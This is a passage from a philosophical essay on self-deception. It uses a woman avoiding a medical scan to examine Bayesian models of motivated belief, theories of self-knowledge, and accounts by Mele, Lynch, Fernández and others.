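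Before the test, she has a 60 per cent chance of ending up at 0.75 and a 40 per cent chance of ending up at 0.125. Her expected credence is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, which is where she started. The same is true of any evidence. Multiplying the chance of a result by the credence she would have after it gives the chance that she receives that result and is well. Adding these up for every possible result gives the chance that she is well, which is her present credence. Economists call this the law of iterated expectations. The test will probably raise her confidence, but a bad result would lower it by more than a clear one would raise it.

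Now suppose she visits a website that prints reassuring stories whether or not its readers are ill. She was certain to find one whether she was well or ill, so finding one should leave her credence at 0.5. Another reader might wrongly think that the site matches stories to each reader's symptoms with about the same accuracy as the blood test. The same story would raise that reader's credence from 0.5 to 0.75.

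Nora turns an honest set of search results into a site of this kind by closing every page that mentions anything serious. She will finish only reassuring pages whatever is wrong with her. If she knows this and allows for it, she learns nothing from the fact that all ten pages she finished were reassuring. But she would also know how many pages she had closed. If she had to close thirty to find those ten, and took that into account as a Bayesian would, her confidence that she is healthy may well fall. It could also fall if a reassuring page mentioned that harmless tiredness usually passes within a month, since hers has lasted six weeks. She might be lucky and find a good argument that she is healthy, but she cannot expect her reading to raise her confidence on average.

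Putting off the scan, by contrast, can protect Nora's confidence from bad news even if she knows exactly what she is doing, because a Bayesian who skips a test keeps the credence she had. It cannot make her more confident than her existing evidence warrants.

People who avoid tests often also fail to revise their beliefs in light of the evidence they already have. *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs* (Bénabou, 2015) describes a study of 700 people who each had a parent with Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, and so began with a 50 per cent chance of having it. A genetic test would have told them for certain, but fewer than 5 per cent took it, even when their symptoms had raised the probability to 99 per cent. Their own average estimate stayed close to 40 per cent. A Bayesian who refused the test would still have raised her estimate as her symptoms got worse. These people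 apparently believed their estimates, because they made much the same decisions about things like retirement and money as people without the gene. But the study does not show whether they knew they were discounting their symptoms.

### Forgetting bad news

The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2002) point out in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* that the law of iterated expectations holds only if a person loses no information over time. They model someone who deceives herself by losing some information.

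The model has two dates. At the first, a person receives either bad news or no news, which counts as good news. At the second, she may have forgotten what she heard. She can make bad news harder to remember by ordinary means, such as dwelling on praise, avoiding people who would remind her, or starting a quarrel that makes her forget the details of a criticism. In the model, she cannot invent memories.

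Bénabou and Tirole are mainly concerned with weak willpower. A woman who plans to write a book may know that tomorrow the effort will put her off more than it should, so she has a reason today to make sure she stays confident of success. They add that the model works equally well for someone who just finds a belief pleasant, which is closer to Nora's case.

When no bad news comes to mind at the second date, there may have been none, or the person may have forgotten it. Let q be the chance that there was no bad news, and λ the chance that she remembers bad news if there was any. Bénabou's 2015 version uses χ for how far she allows for her own forgetting, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The 2002 paper has the same quantity under the letter π. Her confidence that there was no bad news is then

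q / (q + χ(1 − q)(1 − λ)).

Suppose q = 0.5 and λ = 0.2. Of 100 women, 50 receive no bad news. The other 50 do, but only 10 of them remember it, so 90 women remember no bad news. A woman who allows fully for forgetting reasons that 50 of those 90 received none, so she is 0.56 confident that she received none. A woman who makes half the proper allowance counts only 20 of the 40 women who forgot, so her confidence is 50/70, or 0.71, and one who makes no allowance is certain.

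| Allowance for forgetting (χ) | Confidence when no bad news comes to mind | Average confidence of all 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The last column includes the 10 women who remember their bad news and so have no confidence. When the women allow fully for forgetting, the average is the true figure of 0.5. The 40 who forgot are too confident, but the 50 who had no bad news are not confident enough, because they cannot rule out having forgotten some. Bénabou and Tirole write that a Bayesian "cannot consistently fool himself in the same direction."

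Most people can still be overconfident, but only slightly. Suppose 80 women in 100 had bad news and 72 of them forgot it. Those 72 and the 20 who had no bad news would all remember none. If each of these 92 women allowed fully for forgetting, she would be only 22 per cent confident that she had had no bad news. That would still be too high for the 72 who had forgotten it.

The more a woman allows for her own forgetting, the less it deceives her. Some effect remains even if she allows for it fully, because a woman whose confidence is 0.56 after forgetting would have had a confidence of 0 if she had remembered. But 0.56 is the right confidence given what she now knows, so it is more natural to call her badly informed than irrational. Bénabou shows that if comfort rises in proportion to confidence, a person who allows fully for forgetting gets no extra comfort from it on average. The comfort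 she gains when the news was bad is offset by her self-doubt when it was good, and she still bears the consequences of any mistakes.

Forgetting is most misleading for someone with good reason to trust her memory. If λ is 0.9, a woman who fully allows for her forgetting is still 91 per cent confident when no bad news comes to mind. If she nearly always faces unpleasant facts but once puts one out of her mind, she ends up much further from the truth than a habitual forgetter would. Bénabou and Tirole think this can trap people in their habits. A habitual forgetter doesn't fully trust her own good news, so she runs less risk of overconfidence and has less reason to stop forgetting.

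A woman who fully allows for her tendency to forget bad news still doesn't know whether she has forgotten some this time. If Nora remembered struggling to put a phone call from the clinic out of her mind, she could infer that the call had brought bad news. Bénabou and Tirole therefore assume that a person who forgets bad news also forgets the effort of forgetting it, or at least cannot interpret what she remembers. For instance, she may remember drinking a lot of wine at dinner but not whether she drank it to forget or simply because she wanted it.

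Their assumption that people cannot invent memories is too generous. In an experiment that Bénabou describes, people answered four questions from an intelligence test. Two months later they saw the same questions with the answers, along with two they had never seen, and could earn money by correctly recalling how they had done. They were six times as likely to remember a wrong answer as correct than to make the opposite mistake, and 56 per cent "remembered" answering the new questions correctly.

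### Deceiving one's later self

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a view it attributes to Sorensen and Bermúdez with an official who forges her diary. She also deceives a later self who has lost information. For the plan to work fully, she must both forget the forgery and have too high an opinion of herself. If she still knows that she is the sort of person who would forge a diary, she should expect to find innocent entries whether or not she is guilty, so they should reassure her no more than the website should reassure Nora.

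Charles Darwin, by contrast, made it a rule to write down at once any fact that went against his results, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. Bénabou and Tirole quote this rule. Because he had his notes, Darwin did not have to guess how much he had forgotten, unlike the women in the model.

Some plans can succeed even if the person remembers them. The encyclopedia describes an atheist who sets out to believe in God because belief seems the best bet. She comes to believe, remembers why she began, and concludes that God's grace brought her to the truth by a misguided path. Habit can produce much of this change, because people tend to believe what they practise. Johnston calls such processes "autonomous means", since they continue without the person keeping her plan in mind.

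The atheist's conclusion should not reassure her, because the same habits would probably have made her a believer whether or not God exists. But her new belief makes her old tactic look respectable to her. Nora could come to see her own tactic in a similar way if she came to believe that worry was causing her symptoms. She would then know that she avoids the grim pages, and regard avoiding them as a treatment.

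Habit may not produce the belief. A writer on LessWrong, a forum about rationality, describes meeting a woman who decided at school to act as if she believed in God, and who says that she eventually came to believe. He noticed that she kept saying "I believe in God" and never "There is a God", and that she talked about how her belief helped her rather than how God did. He concluded that she believed she had deceived herself about God, but had not. This is a lot to infer from how someone talked in one conversation, especially since religious people often say "I believe" when speaking to someone who doesn't.

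Most self-deception seems to be much quicker than the official's. Nora can sit down worried at nine and go to bed reassured at eleven, which hardly gives her time to forget which pages she closed. Levy also objects that many drawn-out cases like the official's lack the tension typical of self-deceivers.

### Knowing without correcting

A woman who sets her kitchen clock ten minutes fast knows how far off it is. The clock may still get her out of the house on time, because she doesn't stop to subtract when she glances at it in a hurry. Similarly, Nora might not think about how she chose her pages while she is absorbed in reading one.

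Nora's error is also much harder to correct when she does think of it. The woman with the clock only has to subtract ten minutes, while Nora would have to work out what she would have learned from the pages she closed. She could sincerely try to allow for her selective reading and still adjust too little.

In the formula, χ measures how far a person corrects for her forgetting, which is not quite the same as how much she knows about it. χ is 0 both for a woman who doesn't know that she forgets bad news and for one who knows but ignores it. Bénabou calls a person with a χ of 0 naive "or, more generally, able to completely self-deceive". The model therefore shows that self-knowledge limits self-deception when people use it, but it cannot predict whether they will.

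Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, say that self-manipulation must not be too transparent, but that "the thinnest of veils will often suffice." They cite experiments in which people seized on feeble excuses for acting dishonestly or harming others. They also deny that the problem is simply a lack of attention or skill. In studies by Kahan and colleagues, people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy were less prone to self-serving reasoning about neutral questions, but more prone to it about gun control and climate change. If Nora is clever, she may be better than most people at working out how much to allow for her reading, but also at finding reasons not to allow for it.

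### Expecting to see through it

In *Don't Believe You'll Self-Deceive*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) suggests that whether people can deceive themselves deliberately depends partly on whether they think they can. He is responding to a man who said he had consciously chosen to believe in God and who compared his outlook to Orwell's doublethink. Yudkowsky concedes that it is quite easy to go on believing something after realising that the belief has no connection with reality, though he at first wanted to ask how anyone could. A person can accept that an accurate picture of the world would include some claim and still not come to believe it.

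He had once written that people cannot will themselves to believe that the sky is green. He now says he was partly trying to make this true by saying it. He recommends that people keep telling themselves they could never get away with deliberate self-deception, because deep down they would know. If they are ever tempted to try, that thought will come to mind and help spoil the attempt. Nora might then remember, with every comforting paragraph, that she had picked it.

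Yudkowsky offers no evidence that this works, though a thought people have rehearsed could plausibly come to mind when they need it. In the comments, Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was trying to deceive himself into thinking that he could not comfortably deceive himself. He added that actions are deliberate to different degrees, so ruling out the most deliberate kind of self-deception still leaves many less deliberate kinds possible. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only the deliberate kind, and that anyone who wonders whether her self-deception is deliberate has already made it so.

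Another commenter, Hal, pointed out that people who cannot doublethink do not need the advice, while people who can would be telling themselves something false. Yudkowsky answered that it is legitimate to believe such a thing if believing it will make it true, as when someone believes she has the willpower to refuse a biscuit. That seems fair, but nobody can be sure in advance that believing this will give them the willpower.

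The advice also has a danger. In the memory model, a woman who is convinced that she cannot fool herself will see no need to allow for forgetting, so her χ will be 0, and if no bad news comes to mind, she will be certain that there was none. One commenter similarly complained that people who believe they cannot deceive themselves will not look for cases in which they have. Yudkowsky avoids this in principle by restricting the advice to deliberate self-deception, but Nora would have to remember the restriction. It would be safer for her to think that she could see through any trick she noticed, and that there may be others she hasn't noticed.

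*On self-deception*, a post on the same forum, argues against Yudkowsky that a person could knowingly deceive herself by asking a superintelligent AI for arguments for a false conclusion, with errors too subtle for her to find. If she reasoned as a Bayesian, the tactic would fail for the same reason as the reassuring website. She would expect the arguments to seem convincing whether or not their conclusion was true, so she would give no weight to how convincing they seemed. But it can be hard to reject a conclusion when every step towards it looks right, even for someone who knows there must be a mistake somewhere.

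Nora might say that she knows she only read the nice ones, but she feels better. If she means that she is calmer, she need not have a false belief, just as a man can enjoy a compliment he knows is flattery. But she might mean that she is now more confident that she is well. In that case, the tactic would have worked even though she knew she was using it. She may not be able to tell which she means.

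## Knowing what one believes

Suppose that, after an evening of cheerful pages, a friend asks Nora whether she believes that she is well. She could probably answer at once, since people usually say what they believe without first studying their own behaviour. Ellen, the biology student who never looks at her test results, would answer just as quickly, and she may be wrong.

If Nora also cannot tell what she believes, she may think her reading has convinced her when it has only calmed her. She may also become far too sure and think she is only calmer.

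### Looking at the world instead

The philosopher Gareth Evans noticed that people usually answer questions about what they believe by thinking about something other than themselves. In *Eyes Directed Outwards*, Conlan, Merlo and Wright quote a passage in which he imagines being asked whether he thinks there will be a third world war. To answer, Evans would have to attend to the same things as if he were asked whether there will be one. He would think about armies and treaties rather than search his mind for a belief about the war. This is the transparency method, in which a person finds out whether she believes a claim by considering whether it is true.

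It is surprising that people can learn about their own minds by considering geopolitics, because the number of missiles in the world is no evidence of what Evans thinks. *The Puzzle of Transparency* maintains that there must be some explanation of how they do this, especially as they may be sitting still, with no behaviour of their own to observe.

Richard Moran argues that a person can know what she believes by making up her mind. A juror who weighs the testimony and concludes that the defendant is guilty does not need to look inward to learn what she believes, because she formed the belief in reaching that conclusion. Moran accepts that people can also learn about their beliefs in a more detached way. A therapist might persuade a patient that he must believe his parents' divorce was his fault. But if the patient considers whether it was his fault and concludes that it wasn't, he cannot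 endorse that belief as his own, even if the therapist is right that he has it.

In his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, Alex Byrne instead thinks that people follow a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. As Baker explains in *Why Transparency Undermines Economy*, the rule produces true conclusions, even though there are countless facts that nobody believes, because a person can only start from claims that she believes. Barnett, in *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief*, makes the same point about inference in general, that nobody can infer anything from a premise without believing it. The rule works even when the premise is false. A man who wrongly thinks that the shops are open will correctly conclude that he believes they are open.

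### What Nora finds when she asks

On Moran's account, Nora has to consider whether she is well by thinking about her six weeks of tiredness, the doctor's offer and whatever she remembers of her reading. If she gives the cheerful pages the most weight, she concludes that she is well and knows that she believes it. Her belief may be false and badly supported, but she is right that she has it. If she is more honest with herself, she may find that she can't say whether she is well. She then knows that she has no settled view, although a minute earlier she might have said she had one.

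This would not show that she had been wrong a minute earlier. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects that the method may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one. A man asked whether Wales has more sheep than people may work out the answer on the spot, without learning anything about what he believed before. Gertler concludes that the method does not give people knowledge of the beliefs they hold while thinking about other things. This is a serious limitation in Nora's case, because we want to know what she has believed for the past few weeks, and her answer to the friend may come from thinking it through for the first time.

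Byrne's rule seems better suited to old beliefs, because Nora does not have to reopen the question. If she already takes it as a fact that she is well, she can conclude directly that she believes it. But she must start from that belief. The words "I'm well" may come into her head only because she has said them to so many people. If she doesn't believe them, she is not following Byrne's rule, though it may seem to her that she is. Vidal (2019), in *El autoconocimiento de las creencias*, argues against Byrne using a case of self-deception in which someone falsely believes that she believes a claim. Byrne could reply that this person never followed the rule, so the rule is not at fault. That reply does not help Nora much, because she would still have to know whether she was following the rule.

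She also has a reason not to try the method, since it replaces a question about her beliefs with the question of whether she is well, which she has been avoiding for weeks. She would be more comfortable telling her friend what a sensible person would believe after so much reading.

*Reconceiving Self-Knowledge* raises another problem for Moran's account, which may treat each attitude in isolation and so mistake self-deception for self-knowledge. Suppose Nora concludes that she is well and says she believes it. If we consider only that belief, she seems to know her own mind. But she also flinches when the phone rings, and she has casually asked her sister who would look after the cat if she were ever in hospital. If she can't explain any of this, it seems generous to say that she knows what she thinks about her health. Moran could answer that she knows this belief but not some of her other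 attitudes. But the flinching and the question are also reasons to doubt that she has the belief.

### Interpreting oneself

Nora's friend would judge what Nora believes from this sort of evidence, and Peter Carruthers thinks Nora does much the same. On his theory, people understand themselves with the mental system that evolved for understanding others, and this system has no direct access to anyone's beliefs, including one's own. It can access Nora's feelings, mental images and inner speech as well as her behaviour, so she has more evidence than her friend. She interprets this evidence so quickly and unconsciously that she seems simply to know what she believes.

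On Carruthers's theory, Nora concludes that she believes she is well because she hears herself think that it is only tiredness, feels relieved and remembers how often she has told people that she is fine. But she would have the same evidence if she were trying to convince herself and failing. The transparency method would not settle whether she believes she is well either. If she considers whether she is well and silently answers yes, Carruthers would treat that answer as more inner speech for her to interpret. His theory predicts results like choice blindness, since the photograph in a person's hand is excellent evidence about which face he preferred.

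*Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning* counts Carruthers among the sceptics about privileged access to beliefs and describes what people would lose without such access. Maya wants to convince Roman that climate change threatens civilisation. If she knew her own views no better than he did, he might persuade her that she already agreed with him, and she would then see no point in arguing. People seldom lose arguments this way, which suggests that they have some advantage over others in knowing their own beliefs. Carruthers can explain that advantage by the inner speech and feelings that only Maya can draw on. A self-deceived person can also be wrong to resist other people's views of what she believes. If Nora's friend said that Nora didn't seem to believe she was well, Nora ought to take that seriously.

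Eric Schwitzgebel goes further. He thinks people are often wrong even about their feelings and experiences. His wife once told him that he seemed angry about having to do the dishes again. He honestly tried to find out whether he was and found no anger, but he concluded that his wife could read his face better than he could introspect. If he is right, Nora may be wrong even about her relief. She might be too tired to worry and mistake that for relief.

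Schwitzgebel also questions whether people always have a definite belief to find. He holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel as people who believe it typically do. In one of his examples, Juliet has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet she expects less from black students before they speak and is surprised when one says something clever. He thinks it would be misleading to say either that she believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't.

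Nora may be in a similar state. She sleeps soundly, makes plans for the spring and tells people that she is well, but she dreads the phone. There might then be no clear yes or no answer to whether she believes that she is well. She would answer her friend most accurately by describing how she has been behaving and feeling. It would also be unclear whether her tactic had worked, although she could still know what the tactic was.

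### It is raining and I do not believe it

If Nora does have a definite belief about her health, it would be very odd for her to be wrong about what she believes. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say, "It is raining and I do not believe it," even though the sentence could easily be true, since it often rains without people realising. We can sensibly say the same of someone else who is indoors with the curtains drawn.

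Under the transparency method, a person finds out whether she believes it is raining by considering whether it is raining. If she concludes that it is, she will also say that she believes it is. Suppose a woman believes she is ill but also believes that she doesn't believe it. If she put the two beliefs together, she would have to think a version of Moore's sentence, "I am ill and I do not believe that I am." This is stranger than having two conflicting beliefs about when a train leaves. She would need a timetable to settle those, but she could correct her mistake about herself just by asking whether she is ill and noticing her answer.

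Ellen's mistake, if she makes one, is to believe that she believes she is doing well when she doesn't believe it. Some philosophers deny that this can happen. Parrott (2017), in *Self-blindness and self-knowledge*, quotes Sydney Shoemaker's view that believing that one believes something includes, as an essential part, believing it. Parrott contrasts this with the natural thought that being in a mental state is distinct from having a belief about it. If Shoemaker is right, Ellen does believe that she is doing well, and the unopened email needs another explanation, perhaps fear.

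Those who think that a person can be wrong about what she believes still have to explain why people like Ellen are so confident. In *Speaking Sense*, Gregory proposes that sincerely asserting something, aloud or silently, justifies a person in thinking that she believes it. If so, Nora could be justified in thinking that she believes she is well, simply because she has sincerely told her friends so, even if she doesn't believe it.

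### Jack's missed appointments

Jordi Fernández bases an account of self-deception on this kind of mistake. Dohmeyer (2018), in *The Pervasive Quality of Self-Deception*, recounts Fernández's example of Jack, whose habits are much like Nora's. Jack stops reading articles on medical issues, switches channels if they come up on television and changes the subject if they come up in conversation. He has made several appointments for a check-up and forgotten every one. When his relatives ask whether he believes he is sick, he sincerely says no.

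Fernández's explanation is that Jack believes he is sick but wrongly believes that he doesn't believe it. The first belief explains what he does, and the second explains what he says. *Self-deception and self-knowledge* (Fernández, 2013) bases this account on a version of the transparency method. According to a review of his book *Transparent Minds* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Fernández thinks that a person finds out whether she believes something by looking for a state that would normally cause her to believe it, usually her reasons for it. What people think they believe should therefore match their grounds for believing it. Self-deceivers like Jack violate this obligation, which is why we blame them.

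The reviewer objects that some of Fernández's self-deceivers seem to do what his theory recommends. One is a philosopher who says that women are as good at philosophy as men, but has never favoured hiring a woman. Fernández holds that the philosopher believes women are inferior and fails to realise it because he finds no grounds for that belief. But if he looked for grounds and found none, he made no mistake in introspecting. He is to blame for his sexism and for ignoring his own behaviour. The same could be true of Jack, since the example includes no mention of symptoms.

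It is also doubtful that Jack believes he is sick. Fernández argues that he does, because merely wanting to be healthy would not make him avoid medical information. Someone who wants to be healthy should be keen to find out whether he is. Dohmeyer replies that a person can want something to be true without wanting to know whether it is, and adds to Mele's account the condition that the self-deceiver lacks sufficient motivation to know the truth. But lack of interest would explain only why Jack does not buy medical magazines, not why he reaches for the remote control. Fear is a better explanation, and Jack, like Nora, could fear bad news without thinking it likely, in which case he would be right about what he believes.

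Hubbs (2018), in *Self-Deceptive Resistance to Self-Knowledge*, raises another problem with inferring people's beliefs from what they avoid. In an example of Funkhouser's, a wife says that her husband is faithful, but avoids driving past a friend's house when he might be there. Funkhouser concludes that she believes he is having an affair, and only believes that she believes him faithful. Suppose another friend tells her she insists on his faithfulness only because she can't bear the alternative, and she laughs this off. She is avoiding the fact that her view that she believes him faithful is unwarranted. By Funkhouser's reasoning, she must believe what she avoids, so she must believe that this view is both unwarranted and warranted. She would then have contradictory beliefs about her own mind, which is the kind of conflict the theory was meant to avoid.

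### The dragon in the garage

Yudkowsky describes a similar mistake as believing that one believes. He met the woman who had decided at school to act as if she believed in God. LessWrong quotes him as saying that she readily agreed that someone who only wanted the truth would never have thought of God as a hypothesis. The forum's writers commonly distinguish beliefs that control what a person expects to happen from other things called beliefs, and the woman's belief in God seemed to Yudkowsky to have very little effect on what she expected.

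Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with Carl Sagan's story of a man who claims to have a dragon in his garage. When the neighbours ask to see it, he says it is invisible. When they offer to listen for its breathing, he says it makes no sound. When they suggest throwing flour into the air to reveal its shape, he says the flour would pass straight through it. He always has an excuse ready before anyone does the test, so he must expect the test to find nothing. Yudkowsky suggests that the man thinks it is good to believe in the dragon, and therefore thinks he does believe in it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls thinking it good to hold a belief "belief in belief".

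Nora also has an excuse ready whenever the clinic offers her an appointment, but her excuses are weaker evidence of what she expects than the dragon owner's. If he expected a dragon, he would have no reason to avoid the flour, whereas Nora could avoid the scan out of fear even if she expected a clear result. To find out what she expects, we would need a question that her fear would affect less. If her manager asked how many days off she would probably need next month, and she immediately said none, that would be better evidence that she believes she is well than anything she said about the scan.

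### Relief and conviction

Nora could also resist her friend's explanation without secretly believing it. Hubbs discusses the man in the song "What a Fool Believes", who thinks that a woman he used to know once loved him and may come back. A wise friend goes through the evidence against this and tells him he believes it only because the truth would be too painful. The man replies that he believes it because it is true.

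Hubbs thinks the man confuses two kinds of satisfaction. Epistemic satisfaction comes from understanding something, as at the end of a good detective story. A person may want it even when she expects the answer to hurt, like someone who wants to know why a friend betrayed her. The other kind comes from the admiration or approval of others, and Hubbs calls it thumotic, from an ancient Greek word for spirit. He explains how the two can feel alike by drawing on the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's view that the basic feelings behind our emotions vary only in how pleasant and how arousing they are, and that people supply the rest by interpretation. The man enjoys the thought that the woman wants him, and takes his pleasure as a sign that the thought is right. Given similar evidence about another couple, he would see at once that the love was one-sided.

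Nora's relief when she reads that tiredness is usually harmless could likewise feel like having found the answer. This relief has little to do with approval, so Hubbs's second category would have to be wider to include it, though Hubbs admits that the categories are rough. But the comparison with another couple suggests a useful test. Nora could imagine that her brother had the same symptoms and had read the same page. If she would still want him to have the scan, the page has probably comforted her more than it has convinced her.

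If Hubbs is right, a person can look into her own mind, find what feels like conviction and sincerely reject the true explanation of it. Like Jordan's self-deceiver, she takes her self-deception for honesty, and she doesn't know that she is deceiving herself. The man in the song believes that the woman might return. He would come closer to knowing that he is deceiving himself if he admitted that he believes this only because the truth would hurt, and went on believing it. He would then be epistemically akratic, a possibility Hubbs sets aside.

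### "I knew all along"

People who stop deceiving themselves often say they knew the truth all along. In *I Knew All Along* (2024), Orlandi discusses the example of Sasha, whose husband gets calls at odd times, comes home late and receives a flirtatious text. For months she insists he is faithful. Then he admits to an affair, and Sasha leaves him and says she had always known. If she is right, theories like Mele's, on which self-deceivers need not believe the unwelcome truth, do not fit her case.

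Orlandi argues that Sasha is wrong and had only suspected the affair. People who know how something turned out tend to think they could easily have predicted it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Now that Sasha knows about the affair, the late nights and the message seem to point to it so plainly that she thinks she must have believed it at the time. This can also harm her, because if she thinks she saw the truth all along, she has no reason to work out where she went wrong and may make the same mistake again.

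Orlandi considers Sasha's confession a further case of self-deception. This seems less certain, because hindsight bias without a motive is only an error, and people show it even about matters in which they have no stake, such as a foreign election. Sasha may have a motive, since it is less humiliating to have seen through a husband than to have believed his lies, but this would have to be shown in her case. An unreliable confession also doesn't establish that she suspected anything. Her behaviour at the time would be better evidence, for instance if she had started leaving the room whenever his phone rang.

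The argument weakens one of the main reasons for thinking that self-deceivers know the truth. Marcus and van Fraassen both appeal to the thought that a self-deceiver knew all along. Some self-deceivers may have known, but their saying so afterwards is weak evidence that they did.

Suppose Nora finally has the scan and it finds a tumour. She might well say she had known all along. If the scan were clear, she might say she had known it was nothing. But her state of mind before the result would have been the same in either case, and she can't have known both that she was ill and that she was well. She probably knew neither and was afraid.

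Nora may still have known that she was putting off the scan because she was afraid of the result. Her memory could mislead her about that too. Rosu argues that people attribute to themselves an intention to self-deceive only afterwards, as they try to make sense of their reasoning. A message to her sister from the week before the scan, saying that she would rather not find out, would be better evidence than anything she remembered later.

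## Accounts on which self-deceivers need not know what they are doing

Nora may never have written such a message, because she may never have realized that she would rather not find out. Several philosophers think she could still be deceiving herself. They need not dispute what it would take to deceive oneself knowingly, but they deny that a self-deceiver has to know her evidence, her motive or her tactic.

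### Sid and Roz

Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, gives four conditions that are together enough for a person to deceive herself into a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. A motive biases how she treats information that is relevant to it, or seems to be.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief in a normal, or "nondeviant", way.
4. The information she has at the time supports the opposite conclusion more strongly.

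She can meet all four conditions without knowing what her motive is or how it affects her thinking. The condition about causes is meant to exclude flukes. Krstić recounts an objection from the philosopher Robert Audi, who imagines a man who wants to believe a claim and so discusses it only with people who agree. One of them, Eva, happens to have a good argument, and it convinces him. Mele replies that meeting Eva was luck, so the man's bias did not produce his belief in the right way.

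One of Mele's examples is Sid, who is very fond of Roz, a classmate he often studies with. She turns down his invitations and reminds him that she has a boyfriend. Sid decides that she is playing hard to get to make him keep pursuing her and prove that his love matches hers. He therefore counts her refusals as evidence that she loves him. Mele thinks Sid would easily have seen what the refusals meant if he had not wanted Roz to love him.

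Mele does not regard the fourth condition as necessary, so if Nora is ill, he could count her as self-deceived even if her reading has left her with mostly reassuring facts.

### The costlier mistake

A grieving girl lingers over happy photographs because looking at them is pleasant. Reinterpreting a refusal is not pleasant in itself, so Mele needs another explanation of how Sid's wish affects his reading of the evidence. He finds part of one in a theory by the psychologist James Friedrich and others of how people ordinarily test hypotheses. On this theory, people try above all to avoid the mistakes with the worst consequences for them, so they demand more evidence for a conclusion when wrongly accepting it would have bad consequences. A person has one threshold of confidence for accepting a hypothesis and another for rejecting it, and the two can be far apart.

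For Sid, giving up on Roz when she loves him, and so missing the romance he wants, would be worse than pursuing her when she doesn't and suffering some embarrassment. Suppose he will accept that she loves him once he is 60 per cent confident of it, but will accept that she doesn't only once he is 95 per cent confident of that. After several refusals he is 90 per cent confident that she doesn't. A friend with nothing at stake, who needed 80 per cent either way, would have accepted that conclusion and stopped. Sid keeps looking for another explanation of the refusals until he thinks of one. If it makes him 60 per cent confident that she loves him, he stops. In Mele's view, a strong enough aversion to the worse mistake can direct Sid's search even if he doesn't believe that thinking in this way will protect him from it.

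Unequal thresholds would favour the welcome conclusion even among people who weighed all the evidence correctly. Imagine 100 women with Nora's symptoms, half of whom are well. Each starts with a credence of 0.5 that she is well. She then reads honest pages, which change her credence a little at a time, until she reaches one of Sid's thresholds. About 82 of the women will conclude that they are well, and 33 of those will be wrong. The other 18 will conclude that they are ill, and one of those will be wrong. The women's average credence is still 0.5, as the law of iterated expectations requires. If they had all needed 80 per cent confidence for either conclusion, 50 would have reached each one, with ten mistakes on each side.

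A woman who learned she had these thresholds would have no reason to change her credence, because her evidence supports the 0.6 at which she stopped. But she might hesitate to say that she believed she was well.

Lynch (2022), in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*, raises the related objection that the theory probably describes acceptance, which is taking something for granted for practical purposes, rather than belief. He borrows an example from Michael Bratman, in which someone planning building work assumes that every contractor will charge the top of the estimated range, because running out of money halfway would be a disaster. He would reason differently if offered a bet on the final cost. Mele applies the theory to Gordon, a CIA employee suspected of being a double agent, whose colleagues have more to lose by wrongly trusting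 him than by wrongly suspecting him. Lynch points out that they might treat him as guilty to be safe while thinking that he is probably innocent. The objection is strongest when the thresholds alone explain the self-deception. It is weaker in Sid's case, because his search has changed how confident he is, so he would presumably bet on Roz's feelings too.

Nora is a harder case for the theory than Sid. The worse mistake for her would surely be to believe that she is well when she has a tumour, so she ought to demand a great deal of evidence before believing it. Mele emphasises the distress of believing something unwelcome, but Lynch objects that this distress comes whether the belief is true or false, so it is not a harm caused by being mistaken. Mele could answer that the thresholds depend on which mistake a person is most averse to making, and that Nora may be most averse to frightening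 herself over nothing. That is possible, but we would need evidence for it other than how easily she is reassured. One advantage of the theory is that it also covers people who believe what they fear. A jealous husband may decide on thin evidence that his wife is having an affair, because the mistake he most wants to avoid is trusting her wrongly.

### Looking for good news

Lynch thinks that what people do on purpose explains self-deception better than their thresholds do. His main evidence is an experiment by Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken, who gave women an article claiming that caffeine greatly increases the risk of a breast disease associated with cancer. Some of the women drank no coffee, and the others drank between two and seven cups a day. The article described three research reports that supported the link and one that did not. The experimenters had put flaws in all four. A memory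 test showed that the coffee drinkers had not skipped the alarming reports. But compared with the other women, they listed more flaws in those reports and fewer in the reassuring one, and they were more sceptical of the link afterwards.

Lynch argues that the coffee drinkers were searching for flaws, and that people search intentionally. Just as a woman going through her bag for her keys intends to find them, a coffee drinker going through an alarming report intends to find something wrong with it. She does not intend to give herself a belief. She is worried about her health, not about how anxious she will feel if she believes the report, and she would be relieved to find it mistaken. Lynch describes a man whose partner was convicted of hiring someone to kill him and his two sons. He refused to believe she was guilty and paid private investigators to verify her story. He presumably wanted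 them to find out that she was innocent, which is different from wanting them to convince him of it.

This avoids the dynamic paradox without hiding anything from the self-deceiver. She can know that she is looking for flaws, because doing so isn't deceitful. Her search is biased and misleading because she is so keen to find good news that she neglects to check it, or to look as hard for bad news. She need not notice this neglect.

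Lynch also considers what would happen if she did notice. Noticing might end her self-deception, but it might not, because she still wouldn't know whether checking the good news would have revealed anything wrong with it. Someone who has read only the favourable reviews of a restaurant can admit this and still expect to enjoy her dinner. She ought to be a little less confident, but she knows of no particular fault in the food that would change her mind.

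Much of what Nora does fits this account. She wants to learn that her symptoms are harmless, and she searches for pages that explain why they might be. But Lynch distinguishes neglecting to look for bad news from avoiding it, and Nora closes pages when bad news appears. She has also found two excuses for not having the scan. Unlike the coffee drinkers, who read the alarming reports and argued with them, Nora mostly doesn't read that far. So Lynch's theory explains her searching better than her avoidance, which is harder to describe as an oversight.

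### Belladonna

Krstić objects that meeting Mele's conditions is not enough for deception. Sid wants the truth about Roz, reasons badly and gets it wrong, so on Mele's account he has misled himself by mistake, much as Mele misled his son about the keys. Krstić agrees that Sid deceives himself, but thinks Mele's conditions do not explain why.

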